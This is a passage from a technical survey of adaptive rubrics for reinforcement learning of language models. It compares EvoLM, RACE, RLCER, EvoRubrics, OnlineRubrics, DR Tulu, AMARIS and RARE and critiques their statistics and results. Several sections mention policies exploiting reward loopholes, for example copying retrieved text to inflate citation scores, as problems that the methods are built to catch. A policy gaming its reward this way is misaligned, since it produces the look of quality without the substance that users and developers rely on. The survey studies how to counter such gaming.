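The generator's criteria became more specific with training. For a question about blood clotting, the criterion with the most weight at step 100 was a label about the accuracy of the clotting process, which left the judge to decide what accuracy required. By step 1,000, the criteria listed specific things to look for, such as the roles of platelets and clotting factors, and conditions such as hemophilia. For a writing task with formal constraints, an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote "Keyword Frequency", while the trained generator named the keyword and required it at least twice in each paragraph.

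These statistics are crude. A pattern-matching program counted any criterion of 40 characters or fewer as a label, so longer criteria lower the share counted as labels even if they are no more precise. The program counted a criterion as specific if it contained a number, a formula or an exact phrase, without checking whether the value was right.

The embedded answers came partly from the generator's instructions, not only from training. For questions with a short, checkable answer, the instructions specify a main criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to XXX", with a weight of about 0.8. In the rectangle example, the number 144 was already there at step 100, and the table shows that the heaviest criterion carried almost as much weight at step 100 as at step 1,000. In another run, whose instructions called for 5 to 10 criteria and didn't mention a decisive one, the number of criteria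 per rubric rose from 4.9 to 11.4, while the criteria grew only slightly longer. Training seems to add detail in whatever form the instructions favor.

Since the generator has no reference answer, the embedded value is the model's own solution. If that solution is wrong, the judge rewards the policy for repeating the mistake and penalizes correct responses. On short-answer questions, the reward therefore roughly measures whether the policy's answer matches the model's own solution. This works well where the model is usually right, as Qwen3-8B is on GSM8K, and badly where it's usually wrong.

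### Identical rewards under fixed alternation

Fifty steps is an arbitrary length for a phase. The policy may keep training after its rewards have saturated, or the generator may train while the current rubrics still work. Chen, Jiang and colleagues looked for this problem in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on EvoLM's schedule and, every 200 steps, tested it on 100 fixed prompts to count how often advantage collapse occurred.

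| Step | Groups with identical rewards | Rubrics in valid format | Criteria that are only a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% | 9% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% | 4% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% | 5% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% | 12% |

The policy hardly improved in the second half of the run. Its average on five benchmarks rose from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000, after another 250 policy updates.

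The evidence for a late rise in collapse is weak. With 100 prompts, each rate is uncertain by plus or minus nine or ten points, so the rates up to step 800 are indistinguishable and the rise depends on a single checkpoint. The share of valid rubrics fell at the same checkpoint, and some of the identical rewards could come from rubrics that the judge couldn't apply properly.

The run also didn't reproduce the main change in EvoLM's rubrics, which was toward fewer, longer criteria. At step 1,000 its rubrics averaged 5.2 criteria of 60 characters, close to the 5.0 criteria of 57 characters that an untrained Qwen3-8B writes, and 12% of the criteria were labels. Li and colleagues reported 3.0 criteria of 112 characters, with 0.3% labels. Rubrics as detailed as theirs might have collapsed less often, or more often if most of the weight was on one short answer.

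EvoLM's filter keeps collapsed groups out of the policy's updates, so the direct effect of collapse is wasted computation. The program has to generate 1.4 groups for each one it can use at a collapse rate of 29%, and 1.8 at 44%. A less direct effect is that the policy learns only from the prompts that remain.

### How RACE sorts groups

Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, keeps EvoLM's models, prompts and judge but changes which groups of responses train which role, and when. Equal rewards within a group can mean that the rubric misses differences between the responses, or that the responses hardly differ. RACE tries to tell these cases apart by sorting every group of eight responses.

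- **Informative** groups have rewards that differ enough. Only these update the policy.
- **Low-diversity** groups have nearly equal rewards and similar responses. RACE leaves them out of training.
- **Rubric-failed** groups have nearly equal rewards although the responses differ. RACE leaves them out of policy training but stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair for training the generator.

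RACE initially treats rewards as nearly equal if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of the pairs of responses are tied. The program later adjusts both thresholds. At its starting value, the tie threshold can set aside groups worth learning from. If one response in eight succeeds and the other seven score the same, 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) are tied, so RACE sets the group aside however large the gap in scores.

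RACE measures the diversity of responses in meaning, using vectors from another model, and in wording, using the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. It treats a group as lacking diversity only if both measures are low. The wording cutoff of 0.05 is very strict, since even eight identical responses would have a share of 0.125 if no sequence repeated within a response. Nearly every group with equal rewards would therefore count as a failure of the rubric.

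That label can be wrong, because eight correct solutions may use different words and methods and still deserve the same score. RACE would then train the generator to distinguish between equally good responses, which is the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues warn against.

The generator's reward also differs from EvoLM's. If m is the new rubric's margin for a stored pair and m_old is the margin under the old rubric, the reward is

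m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

Suppose the two stored responses scored 0.92 and 0.84, so m_old is 0.08. A new rubric with a margin of 0.04 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that reverses the order by 0.02 gets −0.25. Margins of 0.08 and 0.50 both get the maximum reward of 1, whereas EvoLM would reward the wider margin about six times as much. RACE's formula mostly rewards agreement with the old order, which came from a rubric that RACE had just classified as a failure.

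If the stored responses had exactly the same score, a fixed rule arbitrarily decides which one counts as better, and a new rubric gets full reward for scoring that one only 0.05 higher. Chen and colleagues report that near-ties made up 5% of the sample of rubric training they analyzed, which would make this a minor problem.

That figure is hard to reconcile with how RACE adjusts its cutoffs. It raises or lowers them to try to set aside 20% of groups, but exact ties always qualify, and they alone made up 24.5% of groups in the run. By the published formula, this constant excess would lower the cutoff for the standard deviation to zero within about 100 policy steps and push the cutoff for ties toward 100%. RACE would then set aside little besides tied groups, much as EvoLM's filter does, and most stored pairs would be ties. Either the sample was unusual or the run didn't quite follow the formula.

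### When RACE switches phases

A group counts as saturated if its rewards have a high average and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. Once a running average of the share of saturated groups reaches 40%, RACE stops training the policy and trains the generator instead. It returns to the policy when the generator's average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the previous five.

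These thresholds also adjust during training to bring policy phases closer to 25 steps and rubric phases closer to 12. This constrains the schedule, especially for rubric phases, which can't end before they have filled two windows of five steps. Policy phases still varied, averaging 27.0 steps in the first half of the run and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that an improving policy saturates its rewards sooner.

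RACE's full run took 700 steps, 500 for the policy and 200 for the rubric generator. EvoLM needs 500 of each, so RACE trains the policy for as many steps with fewer than half the generator updates. This substantially reduces the work, because each generator update requires 512 new rubrics and 1,024 judgments.

### What RACE achieved

Of the 32,653 groups sampled during training, 24.5% had identical rewards. The rate was 24.2% around step 50, peaked at about 29%, and fell to 22.4% around step 700. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 27–44% they found under fixed alternation, but they measured that range on 100 test prompts rather than on training batches. The rate was also about as low at step 50, when the generator had had little training, as at the end. RACE may have kept collapse from getting worse, but collapse remained common.

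Nearly all the collapsed groups had uniformly high scores. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of them, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. About three quarters of all groups had no response below 0.8, and this share barely changed during training. The average standard deviation within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064. The policy's scores stayed near the top of the scale for the whole run, even though the criteria adapted to the policy.

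On eight benchmarks, the RACE policy averaged 73.0 and the EvoLM policy 71.3. RACE scored higher on all eight, but two, BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) and PopQA, account for more than half of the total gain. On GSM8K and MBPP+ (a programming test), the difference was 0.2 points or less.

The paper describes this as a controlled comparison under a unified protocol. However, its appendix describes the baseline results as "previously reported", and they match EvoLM's published table exactly. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their own policy, averaging three runs, and compared it with results another group had produced using its own software and hardware. Small differences in set-up can matter here. The two-model version of EvoLM, which ties with the standard version on EvoLM's full set of twelve tasks, averages 71.9 on these eight.

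The average leaves out four of EvoLM's tasks: MATH, HumanEval+, IFEval and AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues give a good reason for omitting IFEval. The standard test checks the constraints against the model's private reasoning as well as its answer, so it counts violations that no user would see. When they scored only the final answers, they got 78.2 for RACE and 77.6 for their own rerun of EvoLM. They give no reason for omitting the other three. EvoLM had its largest lead over other methods on HumanEval+ (86.2, with the next best at 80.5), and AlpacaEval is the only open-ended task of the twelve, the kind where rubrics are most needed.

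The best evidence for RACE's schedule is a comparison within the paper. When Chen and colleagues kept the sorting but returned to 50 steps for each role, the average fell to 71.3. Both versions used their own code, so software differences can't explain the drop.

### Criteria tested against verified answers

RLCER, a method from ByteDance and university researchers, uses known answers to mathematics problems as outside evidence that a response is good, which EvoLM and RACE lack. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is meant to reward the reasoning that leads to an answer as well as the answer itself. One model again plays both roles. It solves each problem several times and, for each solution, writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate, fixed judge decides which solutions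 meet each criterion.

A criterion counts only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and the correlation between meeting it and reaching a correct final answer is above 0.2. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct. If three correct solutions and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. If two correct solutions and two wrong ones meet it, the correlation is 0 and the criterion doesn't count.

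With only eight solutions, this test is lenient. A criterion unrelated to correctness that four of the eight happen to meet would pass 24% of the time by chance. Training over many problems should still make bad criteria rarer, since the generator's reward is the share of its criteria that pass, plus a point for correct format.

The solver's reward is

r = 1 or −1 for the final answer + a score from 0 to 1 for the criteria

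A correct solution therefore always gets at least 1, and a wrong one never gets more than 0. Even misleading criteria can only change the ranking among correct solutions or among wrong ones. EvoLM has no such safeguard, because its rubric provides the whole reward.

The test needs both right and wrong answers. If every solution to a problem is correct, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can pass. RLCER therefore can't help with problems the policy always solves, even though the policy can't learn from the answer alone on those problems.

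RLCER updates both the generator and the solver in every step. To test whether training the generator matters, Sheng and colleagues ran a version that rewarded it only for correct format. In that run, the criteria became easier for the solver to meet, and their correlation with correct answers stayed flat. With the full reward, the correlation rose and the criteria became harder to meet. This is direct evidence that training a generator can counteract saturation, at least where correct answers are available to train it on. The full version also reached higher accuracy on mathematics.

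In the main comparison, with training on final answers alone, RLCER raised the average score on seven mathematics and science tests by 1.3 points for an eight-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a four-billion-parameter one. Sheng and colleagues didn't test a fixed rubric, since even the version without the full generator reward wrote new criteria throughout training.

### Updating both within each step

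*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also updates the policy and the generator in every step, but for open-ended questions. (*EvoRubric*, without the final s, is a different paper.) *EvoRubrics* gives each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared model that doesn't change. Training one role therefore doesn't change the other's weights, unlike in EvoLM.

For each question, the policy writes M answers and the generator writes N rubrics. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over all the rubrics. A rubric's reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

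- **Discrimination:** the standard deviation of the scores it gives the M answers.
- **Diversity:** how much its criteria differ from each other in meaning.
- **Alignment:** how similar the judge finds it to an existing rubric for the question.
- **Constructiveness:** how much the answers improve, as measured by the existing rubric, when the policy revises them with the new one.

The discrimination part is the standard deviation of the sampled answers' scores, so it rewards almost exactly the quantity in the variance theorem. A rubric that gives four answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 earns 0.05, while one that gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 earns 0.29. Ding and colleagues call the process adversarial because the policy gains from high scores and the generator gains from criteria that some answers fail.

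But a rubric that gives those four scores in reverse order, with the worst answer scored highest, also gets 0.29. Only alignment and constructiveness favor the correct order, and both rely on existing rubrics, which in training were the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. Averaging also weakens the incentive, because two rubrics that each separate the answers well but in opposite orders give every answer the same average reward.

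Ding and colleagues also tested a fully self-supervised variant, which drops alignment and measures improvement with the generated rubric. Only the model's existing knowledge and the way the judge applies the criteria can then favor good answers over bad ones. They report that this variant still achieves meaningful gains, and that the full method beats both fixed rubrics and earlier adaptive methods. The evaluation included HealthBench's hard cases, other medical questions and two general tests of conversation and instruction following. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, which may have inflated the results.

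### Alternating the generator with the judge

Rubric-ARM (Xu et al., 2026), which several papers discuss together with EvoLM, alternates between training the rubric generator and training the judge. Both learn from pairs of responses with preference labels. The policy trains only afterwards, with the generator and judge fixed, so the criteria don't adapt to it.

They argue that alternating reduces the variance of the gradient. A rubric's reward depends on the rubric and on the judge that applies it. If the generator and the judge both change at once, a rubric can gain or lose reward simply because the judge has changed, which adds noise to the generator's updates. Training one while the other is held fixed removes that noise. EvoLM removes it more simply by never changing the judge. The drawback, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the generator can only learn to write criteria simple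 enough for a small fixed judge to apply.

| Method | What it trains | When | What makes a rubric good | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | Policy and generator | 50 steps each | It separates newer responses from older ones | None |
| RACE | Policy and generator | Switches when rewards saturate or the generator stops improving | It separates stored pairs in their old order | None |
| RLCER | Policy and generator | Both in every step | Its criteria correlate with correct answers | Verified answers |
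| EvoRubrics | Policy and generator | Both in every step | It spreads scores and resembles existing rubrics, among other things | Existing rubrics, which the self-supervised variant omits |
| Rubric-ARM | Generator and judge | In turn, before policy training | It leads the judge to the labeled preference | Preference labels |

All of them also depend on a pretrained judge. "None" in the table means that only the judge and the policy's own outputs affect the reward.

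### Results against fixed rubrics

Most of the available numbers come from Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B policies with several methods for 500 steps each. They used rubrics from GPT-4.1 and from an untrained Qwen3-8B as fixed baselines. The eight-task column comes from Chen and colleagues.

| Source of the criteria | Twelve tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
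| Fixed: untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM's released models, unchanged during policy training | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| RLCER, trained by Li and colleagues | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| EvoLM | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| RACE | – | 73.0 |

EvoLM's advantage over the better fixed baseline is 1.8 points on twelve tasks but only 0.3 on eight, so it depends heavily on the four tasks that RACE's average omits. RLCER does no better than the fixed rubrics in either column. This is a difficult test for RLCER because Li and colleagues trained it only on mathematics, and most of the tasks are in other subjects.

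Part of EvoLM's gain comes from training a generator at all. When Li and colleagues trained the generator first and froze it while the policy trained, the average reached at most 68.3, so continuing to adapt the rubrics added about one point. With OLMo-3-7B as the base model instead, the whole method scored 64.0, compared with 63.9 for fixed rubrics. Neither paper's comparison includes Qwen3-8B's score before training, so the table shows which criteria worked better but not how much any of them improved the model.

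## Having a language model rewrite the criteria during training

The other main family of adaptive methods uses a general language model with frozen weights, rather than a trained rubric generator. The model reads the policy's recent outputs and edits the criteria. Researchers don't have to design a reward for training a rubric generator, and a strong model can write usable criteria from the first step. But that model is often much stronger than the policy. If the policy ends up better than one trained on fixed criteria, the reason may be that the criteria changed during training, or only that a strong model wrote more of them.

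These methods share the premise, stated in *EvoRS* (2026), that developers need to check a reward on what the policy writes during training, not only on a fixed set of responses.

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, April 2025) describes an early case, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). A second model, the meta-reward model, keeps refining the judge's prompt while the policy trains. MPO was meant to keep policies from exploiting flaws in a fixed reward and to reduce the work of writing good judge prompts by hand. It revises criteria that many training prompts share, so it can't easily add a requirement that matters for only one of them. Most later methods edit a separate rubric for each prompt.

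### New criteria from pairs of responses

OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, introduced in October 2025, starts from human-written rubrics and adds to them at every training step. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight responses and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
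2. The model o3-mini reads one response from each, together with the existing rubric, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into new criteria with positive weights. Its instructions tell it to look for responses that exploit loopholes, and forbid any criterion that isn't based on one of the two responses.
3. After eight such comparisons, a further call merges overlapping criteria, which leaves about eight.
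4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO uses the result as the reward.

The published algorithm discards the new criteria after each step, so the next visit to the same prompt starts again from the human rubric.

In one example from the paper, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention it, so both score 1. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. If the comparison produces a criterion worth 3 points for stating that specificity, the rewards become 12/12 = 1.00 and 9/12 = 0.75, and the policy can learn from the difference.

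Rezaei and colleagues present that statement as a desirable quality the rubric had missed, but it's false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Comparing responses shows how they differ, but deciding which difference is an improvement still takes knowledge of the subject.

Their formal argument has the same gap. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The gradient used in training then differs from the true one by at most

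‖g_true − g_used‖ ≤ √( E ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖² ) · Σ_missing |w_j|

where the sum covers the weights of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but only if the criterion really belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. A wrong criterion introduces an error that the formula doesn't include.

New criteria also dilute the old ones. For a sample prompt about synthesizing a chemical from glyoxal, the human rubric's positive weights add up to 51. OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43, so nearly half of the positive weight came from o3-mini. Some additions repeat human criteria, such as using glyoxal as the starting material, which then counts twice.

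Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two datasets. One has 1,500 general prompts with about 10 criteria each, and the other has 1,864 expert prompts in the sciences and mathematics with about 18 criteria each. In the table, only the GPQA-Diamond column shows results from the policies trained on expert prompts.

| Training reward | Rubric score, held-out general prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | The same, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
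|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics plus o3-mini's criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

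The largest gain over fixed human rubrics is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but it shrinks to 2.4 points for the same policy after correction for length. Much of the 8.6-point gain probably reflects longer answers. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of the test's 198 questions.

### Criteria from search results

A judge that doesn't know the subject can't reliably check a long research report, so *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) bases the criteria on retrieved text. DR Tulu is an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the retrieved documents. These criteria stay in use throughout training.

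At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's responses to a question, including the search results behind them, and adds criteria to the rubric. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that appear in at least one response but aren't yet in the rubric. Negative criteria penalize undesirable behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score.

The rubric writer has the results of several searches, while each response could draw only on the results of its own. Shao and colleagues argue that this extra information makes judging a report easier than writing one. If they are right, the rubric writer doesn't have to be a stronger model than the policy.

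Adding criteria at every step would keep increasing the computation needed for scoring, so the program stores the added ones in a buffer of limited size. GPT-4.1-mini scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The program deletes every added criterion on which all the responses get the same score, then keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviations.

This rule favors criteria that split the responses evenly. With eight responses and scores of 0 or 1, a criterion that half of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a criterion that only one response fails. When the buffer is full, the program therefore drops criteria for rare errors first, however serious the errors are. It also deletes a criterion that no response meets, even though meeting it may be what the policy should learn next.

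Shao and colleagues first compared different kinds of fixed rubrics. They trained an early version of the model for 500 steps on scientific questions and tested it on four benchmarks of long reports.

| Fixed criteria | Literature questions (SQAv2) | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
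| Rubrics written without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Rubrics written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three improved the policy on SQAv2, which is close to the training questions. The two rubrics that didn't use search made it worse on the other benchmarks, while those based on search results avoided most of the decline. In a longer run, adding the evolving criteria to the search-based ones raised the average score on three of these benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

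### A memory of earlier edits

In both of these methods, the model that writes the criteria receives only the current responses and rubric, so it can't detect whether a similar edit failed 50 steps earlier or an old problem has come back. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a system that keeps a searchable record of the whole run.

For every response, the open model GPT-OSS-120B writes a report on signs of reward exploitation, flaws in the criteria, and what the policy should learn next. GPT-5.1 summarizes the reports for the step. It then receives the four previous summaries and retrieves older documents using roughly ten search queries that it writes, for example about a suspected flaw in a criterion.

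GPT-5.1 uses this evidence to make one of three kinds of update. A defensive update corrects bad behavior that the criteria allow. A curriculum update raises the standard when the current criteria look saturated and the record confirms that the policy has mastered the easier requirements. A maintenance update leaves the rubric mostly as it is. GPT-5.1 can create, reword, delete, merge, split or reweight criteria, and it saves its reasons so that it can use them in later updates.

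AMARIS can maintain one list of criteria for a whole task or a separate rubric for each prompt. With a single list, memory raised the score on GPQA-Diamond from 39.2 to 41.1 and on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, from 57.3 to 60.4. Using only recent summaries gave a little under half of each gain, and using only search gave roughly a third.

### Replacing a saturated criterion

AMARIS may change any criterion, including ones that still separate good responses from bad. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion in whole numbers from 0 to that criterion's maximum. It may replace a criterion only when it has stopped being informative, meaning that all eight responses to a prompt get full marks on it. A criterion that every response fails stays in the rubric, because it may describe something the policy hasn't yet learned.

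GPT-5.4 reads the eight responses and replaces up to three eligible criteria with checks for differences that the rest of the rubric misses. Each new criterion keeps the maximum score of the one it replaces. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, rescores the same eight responses on the new criteria before GRPO updates the policy. The revised rubric stays in use the next time the prompt comes up.

Tian and colleagues tested RARE mainly on writing scripts for short videos. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story got full marks for containing the elements the user had asked for. The language model replaced this criterion with one about whether the plot explained the strange events. The table shows the marks for four of these scripts. The marks on the new criterion match the paper's description, but the maximum of 2 and the marks on the other criteria are invented.

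| Script | Other criteria (max. 6) | Old criterion (max. 2) | Reward before | Advantage before | New criterion (max. 2) | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ending explains the clues | 5 | 2 | 0.875 | +0.58 | 2 | 0.875 | +1.51 |
| B: the explanation is incomplete | 5 | 2 | 0.875 | +0.58 | 1 | 0.750 | +0.30 |
| C: the ghost is "a fear of failure", and the events stay unexplained | 5 | 2 | 0.875 | +0.58 | 0 | 0.625 | −0.90 |
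| D: the explanation is incomplete | 4 | 2 | 0.750 | −1.73 | 1 | 0.625 | −0.90 |

After the replacement, the policy learns to write fewer scripts like C, whereas before it would have learned to write more of them because C scored as well as A. A's reward now stands out from the others, and the standard deviation of the rewards nearly doubles, from 0.054 to 0.104. Script D's reward falls by as much as the average does, so it stays equally far below the average, but its advantage becomes less negative because GRPO divides that distance by the larger standard deviation.

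The maximum total stays at 8, so the reward still runs from 0 to 1. Under GRPO, the balance between criteria matters more than the reward's range, because rescaling all the rewards wouldn't change the advantages. In RARE, a revision can't change any reward by more than the replaced criteria's share of the total, which here is 2/8 = 0.25. OnlineRubrics has no such limit, so o3-mini's criteria could make up nearly half of the weight in the glyoxal example.

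A replacement criterion doesn't always help. When GPT-5.4 wrote criteria that gave full marks for avoiding flaws it had observed, the eight scripts didn't all get the same score in 78% of revisions, compared with 68% for criteria about desirable qualities. Tian and colleagues suggest that a criterion about a flaw tells the policy what to fix but leaves it free to choose how. Some of the criteria about flaws initially left room for improvement and were unchanged when they came up again in the second pass through the prompts. About a quarter of these had become saturated by then.

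The policy could also stop meeting a requirement that no longer earns reward. To test this, Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts later in training and scored them on the criteria that RARE had removed. At the end of training, 90% of the scripts still met those criteria in full. But all eight scripts met them for only 66% of the prompts, so the old criteria would again have distinguished between the scripts for about a third of the prompts.

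RARE probably replaces some criteria too early. If a policy meets a requirement 90% of the time, eight independent responses will all meet it 43% of the time, and RARE will then treat the requirement as mastered. A natural addition to the method would be to restore a replaced criterion when the policy starts failing it again.

### What the rewriting costs

The methods differ widely in how much extra work they give to other models.

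| Method | Writer of new criteria | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | Eight comparisons and a merge for each prompt in every step |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | One call for each prompt in every step, with all responses and search results as input |
| AMARIS | GPT-5.1 | A report on every response by GPT-OSS-120B, then summaries, searches and an update |
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | One call to write replacements and one to rescore, only when a criterion saturates |

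Of the methods with a full count of calls, RARE adds the fewest. In its runs on three types of video script, just under a third of the groups of responses led to a revision, for a total of 3,336. Each revision needs only one rescoring call, because the judge scores all eight scripts together. The runs used 92,176 calls in total, 7.8% more than with fixed rubrics. OnlineRubrics makes 36,000 comparisons in three passes through its 1,500 general prompts, in addition to the scoring calls.

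AMARIS processes about 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over 400 steps. GPT-OSS-120B's reports account for 86% of these tokens. If training waits for each update, a run takes about 146 hours, 92% longer than with fixed criteria. Wu and colleagues therefore run the updates in the background and let the judge use criteria that are up to one version old. This cuts the added time to 5% and hardly affects the results, though it doesn't reduce the computation. Updating every second step would save more, and on several benchmarks it did slightly better than updating every step.

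A revision that covers many prompts requires far fewer calls. Tian and colleagues also tested a version of RARE that revised one shared list five times per run. It added only 255 calls, or 0.3%, but improved the policy less.

### Changing criteria or a stronger writer

A test of whether changing the criteria helps should have the same model write both the fixed and the changing criteria. In the main comparison in OnlineRubrics, humans wrote the fixed rubrics and o3-mini wrote the additions, so it doesn't meet this condition. Rezaei and colleagues also include a partial control, in which o3-mini adds criteria after reading single responses from the starting model. On held-out general prompts, this control gains 1.9 points over human rubrics alone, compared with 2.2 for the better version of OnlineRubrics. On AlpacaEval it gains 1.7 points, compared with 8.6, and on Arena-Hard and GPQA-Diamond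 it does worse than human rubrics alone.

So having o3-mini write extra criteria isn't enough to explain the gains outside the training data. But the control differs from OnlineRubrics because o3-mini is given one response instead of two, and never one from the current policy. Comparing pairs of responses from the starting model would have shown which difference matters.

RARE has a better control because GPT-5.4 wrote both the fixed rubrics and the revisions after reading the policy's scripts. The scores are averages over three types of video and four training runs.

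| Criteria during training | Script quality (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, one list for each type of video | 72.8 |
| Fixed, one rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| MPO, adapted to this task | 71.6 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to this task | 70.4 |
| RARE, one list for each type of video | 73.9 |
| RARE, one rubric for each prompt | 75.8 |

With the same writer and judge, replacing saturated criteria scored 3.8 points higher than keeping each prompt's rubric fixed. The two older adaptive methods scored below their fixed counterparts, even though GPT-5.4 wrote their revisions too. Repeated revision by a strong writer can therefore produce worse results than fixed criteria. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the older methods, because their competitors adapted them and this version of DR Tulu's method had no search results to work from.

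GPT-5.4 also graded the final scripts, and its preferences had more chances to shape the changing criteria than the fixed ones. Tian and colleagues checked for this bias with other judges. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the RARE scripts for all three types of video. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs without knowing which policy wrote each script, and the majority favored RARE in 38 pairs and the fixed rubrics in 13. RARE's gains on two general writing benchmarks were smaller, and they are weaker evidence because the initial criteria came with the datasets and GPT-5.4 wrote only the replacements.

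Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of a single revision. For each type of video, they continued training from the same checkpoint with either the old or the revised shared list. After 20 steps, the models trained with the revised list scored an average of 0.8 points higher. This is direct evidence that the revision helped, but not that the criteria have to keep changing, since the revised list might have worked just as well from the start.

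AMARIS is the only one of these systems tested against that possibility. Wu and colleagues trained a new policy with the final criteria from an earlier run, keeping those criteria fixed throughout training. The right-hand column shows the average across all seven of their benchmarks.

| Criteria, one list for each task | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
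| Written after the first step, then fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| Revised throughout, without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 | 53.2 |
| Taken from the end of an AMARIS run, then fixed | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Revised throughout, with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 | 54.8 |

Training with AMARIS's final criteria fixed throughout gives 1.5 of the 1.7 points that AMARIS gains over its first criteria. Changing the criteria during the run adds the other 0.2. On six of the seven benchmarks, the difference between fixed and changing criteria is smaller than the spread between repeated tests of one trained policy. Wu and colleagues argue that a fixed list can't provide different criteria for early and late training, but in these results that limitation makes little difference to the scores.

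Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better criteria rather than from when they change. The better criteria still came from watching a policy train, since the list GPT-5.1 wrote after the first step did worse. A developer could run AMARIS once and reuse the final list, although Wu and colleagues warn that it may transfer imperfectly to other models. The result may also hold only for general lists, which have to suit many prompts and so can't become as specific as criteria for a single prompt. RARE gained much more from rubrics for each prompt than from shared lists, but Tian and colleagues didn't train a new policy on its final rubrics.

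These results don't show whether the model that rewrites the criteria has to be strong. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave better results than GPT-4o when summarizing and updating, and that the smaller GPT-5-mini closed much of the gap. Shao and colleagues tested the question most directly by replacing both GPT models in DR Tulu with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from. They report average gains after 1,000 steps of 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.7 with the GPT models, and conclude that the method doesn't depend on a stronger model.

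The individual scores support this less well. The published average for the policy before reinforcement learning is about half a point too low, and correcting it gives average gains of 3.9 and 5.1 points. Most of both gains comes from SQAv2, where scores rose by about 13 points with either judge. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.8 points with Qwen3-8B and nearly three times that, 2.3 points, with the stronger GPT models. Part of this difference may arise because Qwen3-8B has a shorter context and so was given only the final answers when it wrote criteria.

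Before this stage, the policy had also learned from 16,000 examples written by GPT-5, a stronger model. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy on fixed rubrics written by Qwen3-8B, so the 3.9-point gain measures the whole training method. Changing the criteria could account for anywhere from none to most of that gain.

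## Benchmark scores and policy quality in the adaptive experiments

Some of the experiments with adaptive rubrics measured both the rubrics' scores on a reward benchmark and the quality of the policies trained with them. The policies all started from Qwen3-8B, and the rewards ranged from a scalar model near the top of RewardBench 2 to rubrics that did little better than guessing. Li and colleagues' EvoLM paper concludes that static benchmarks can't capture what makes co-evolving rubrics useful.

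### A scalar reward model against rubrics

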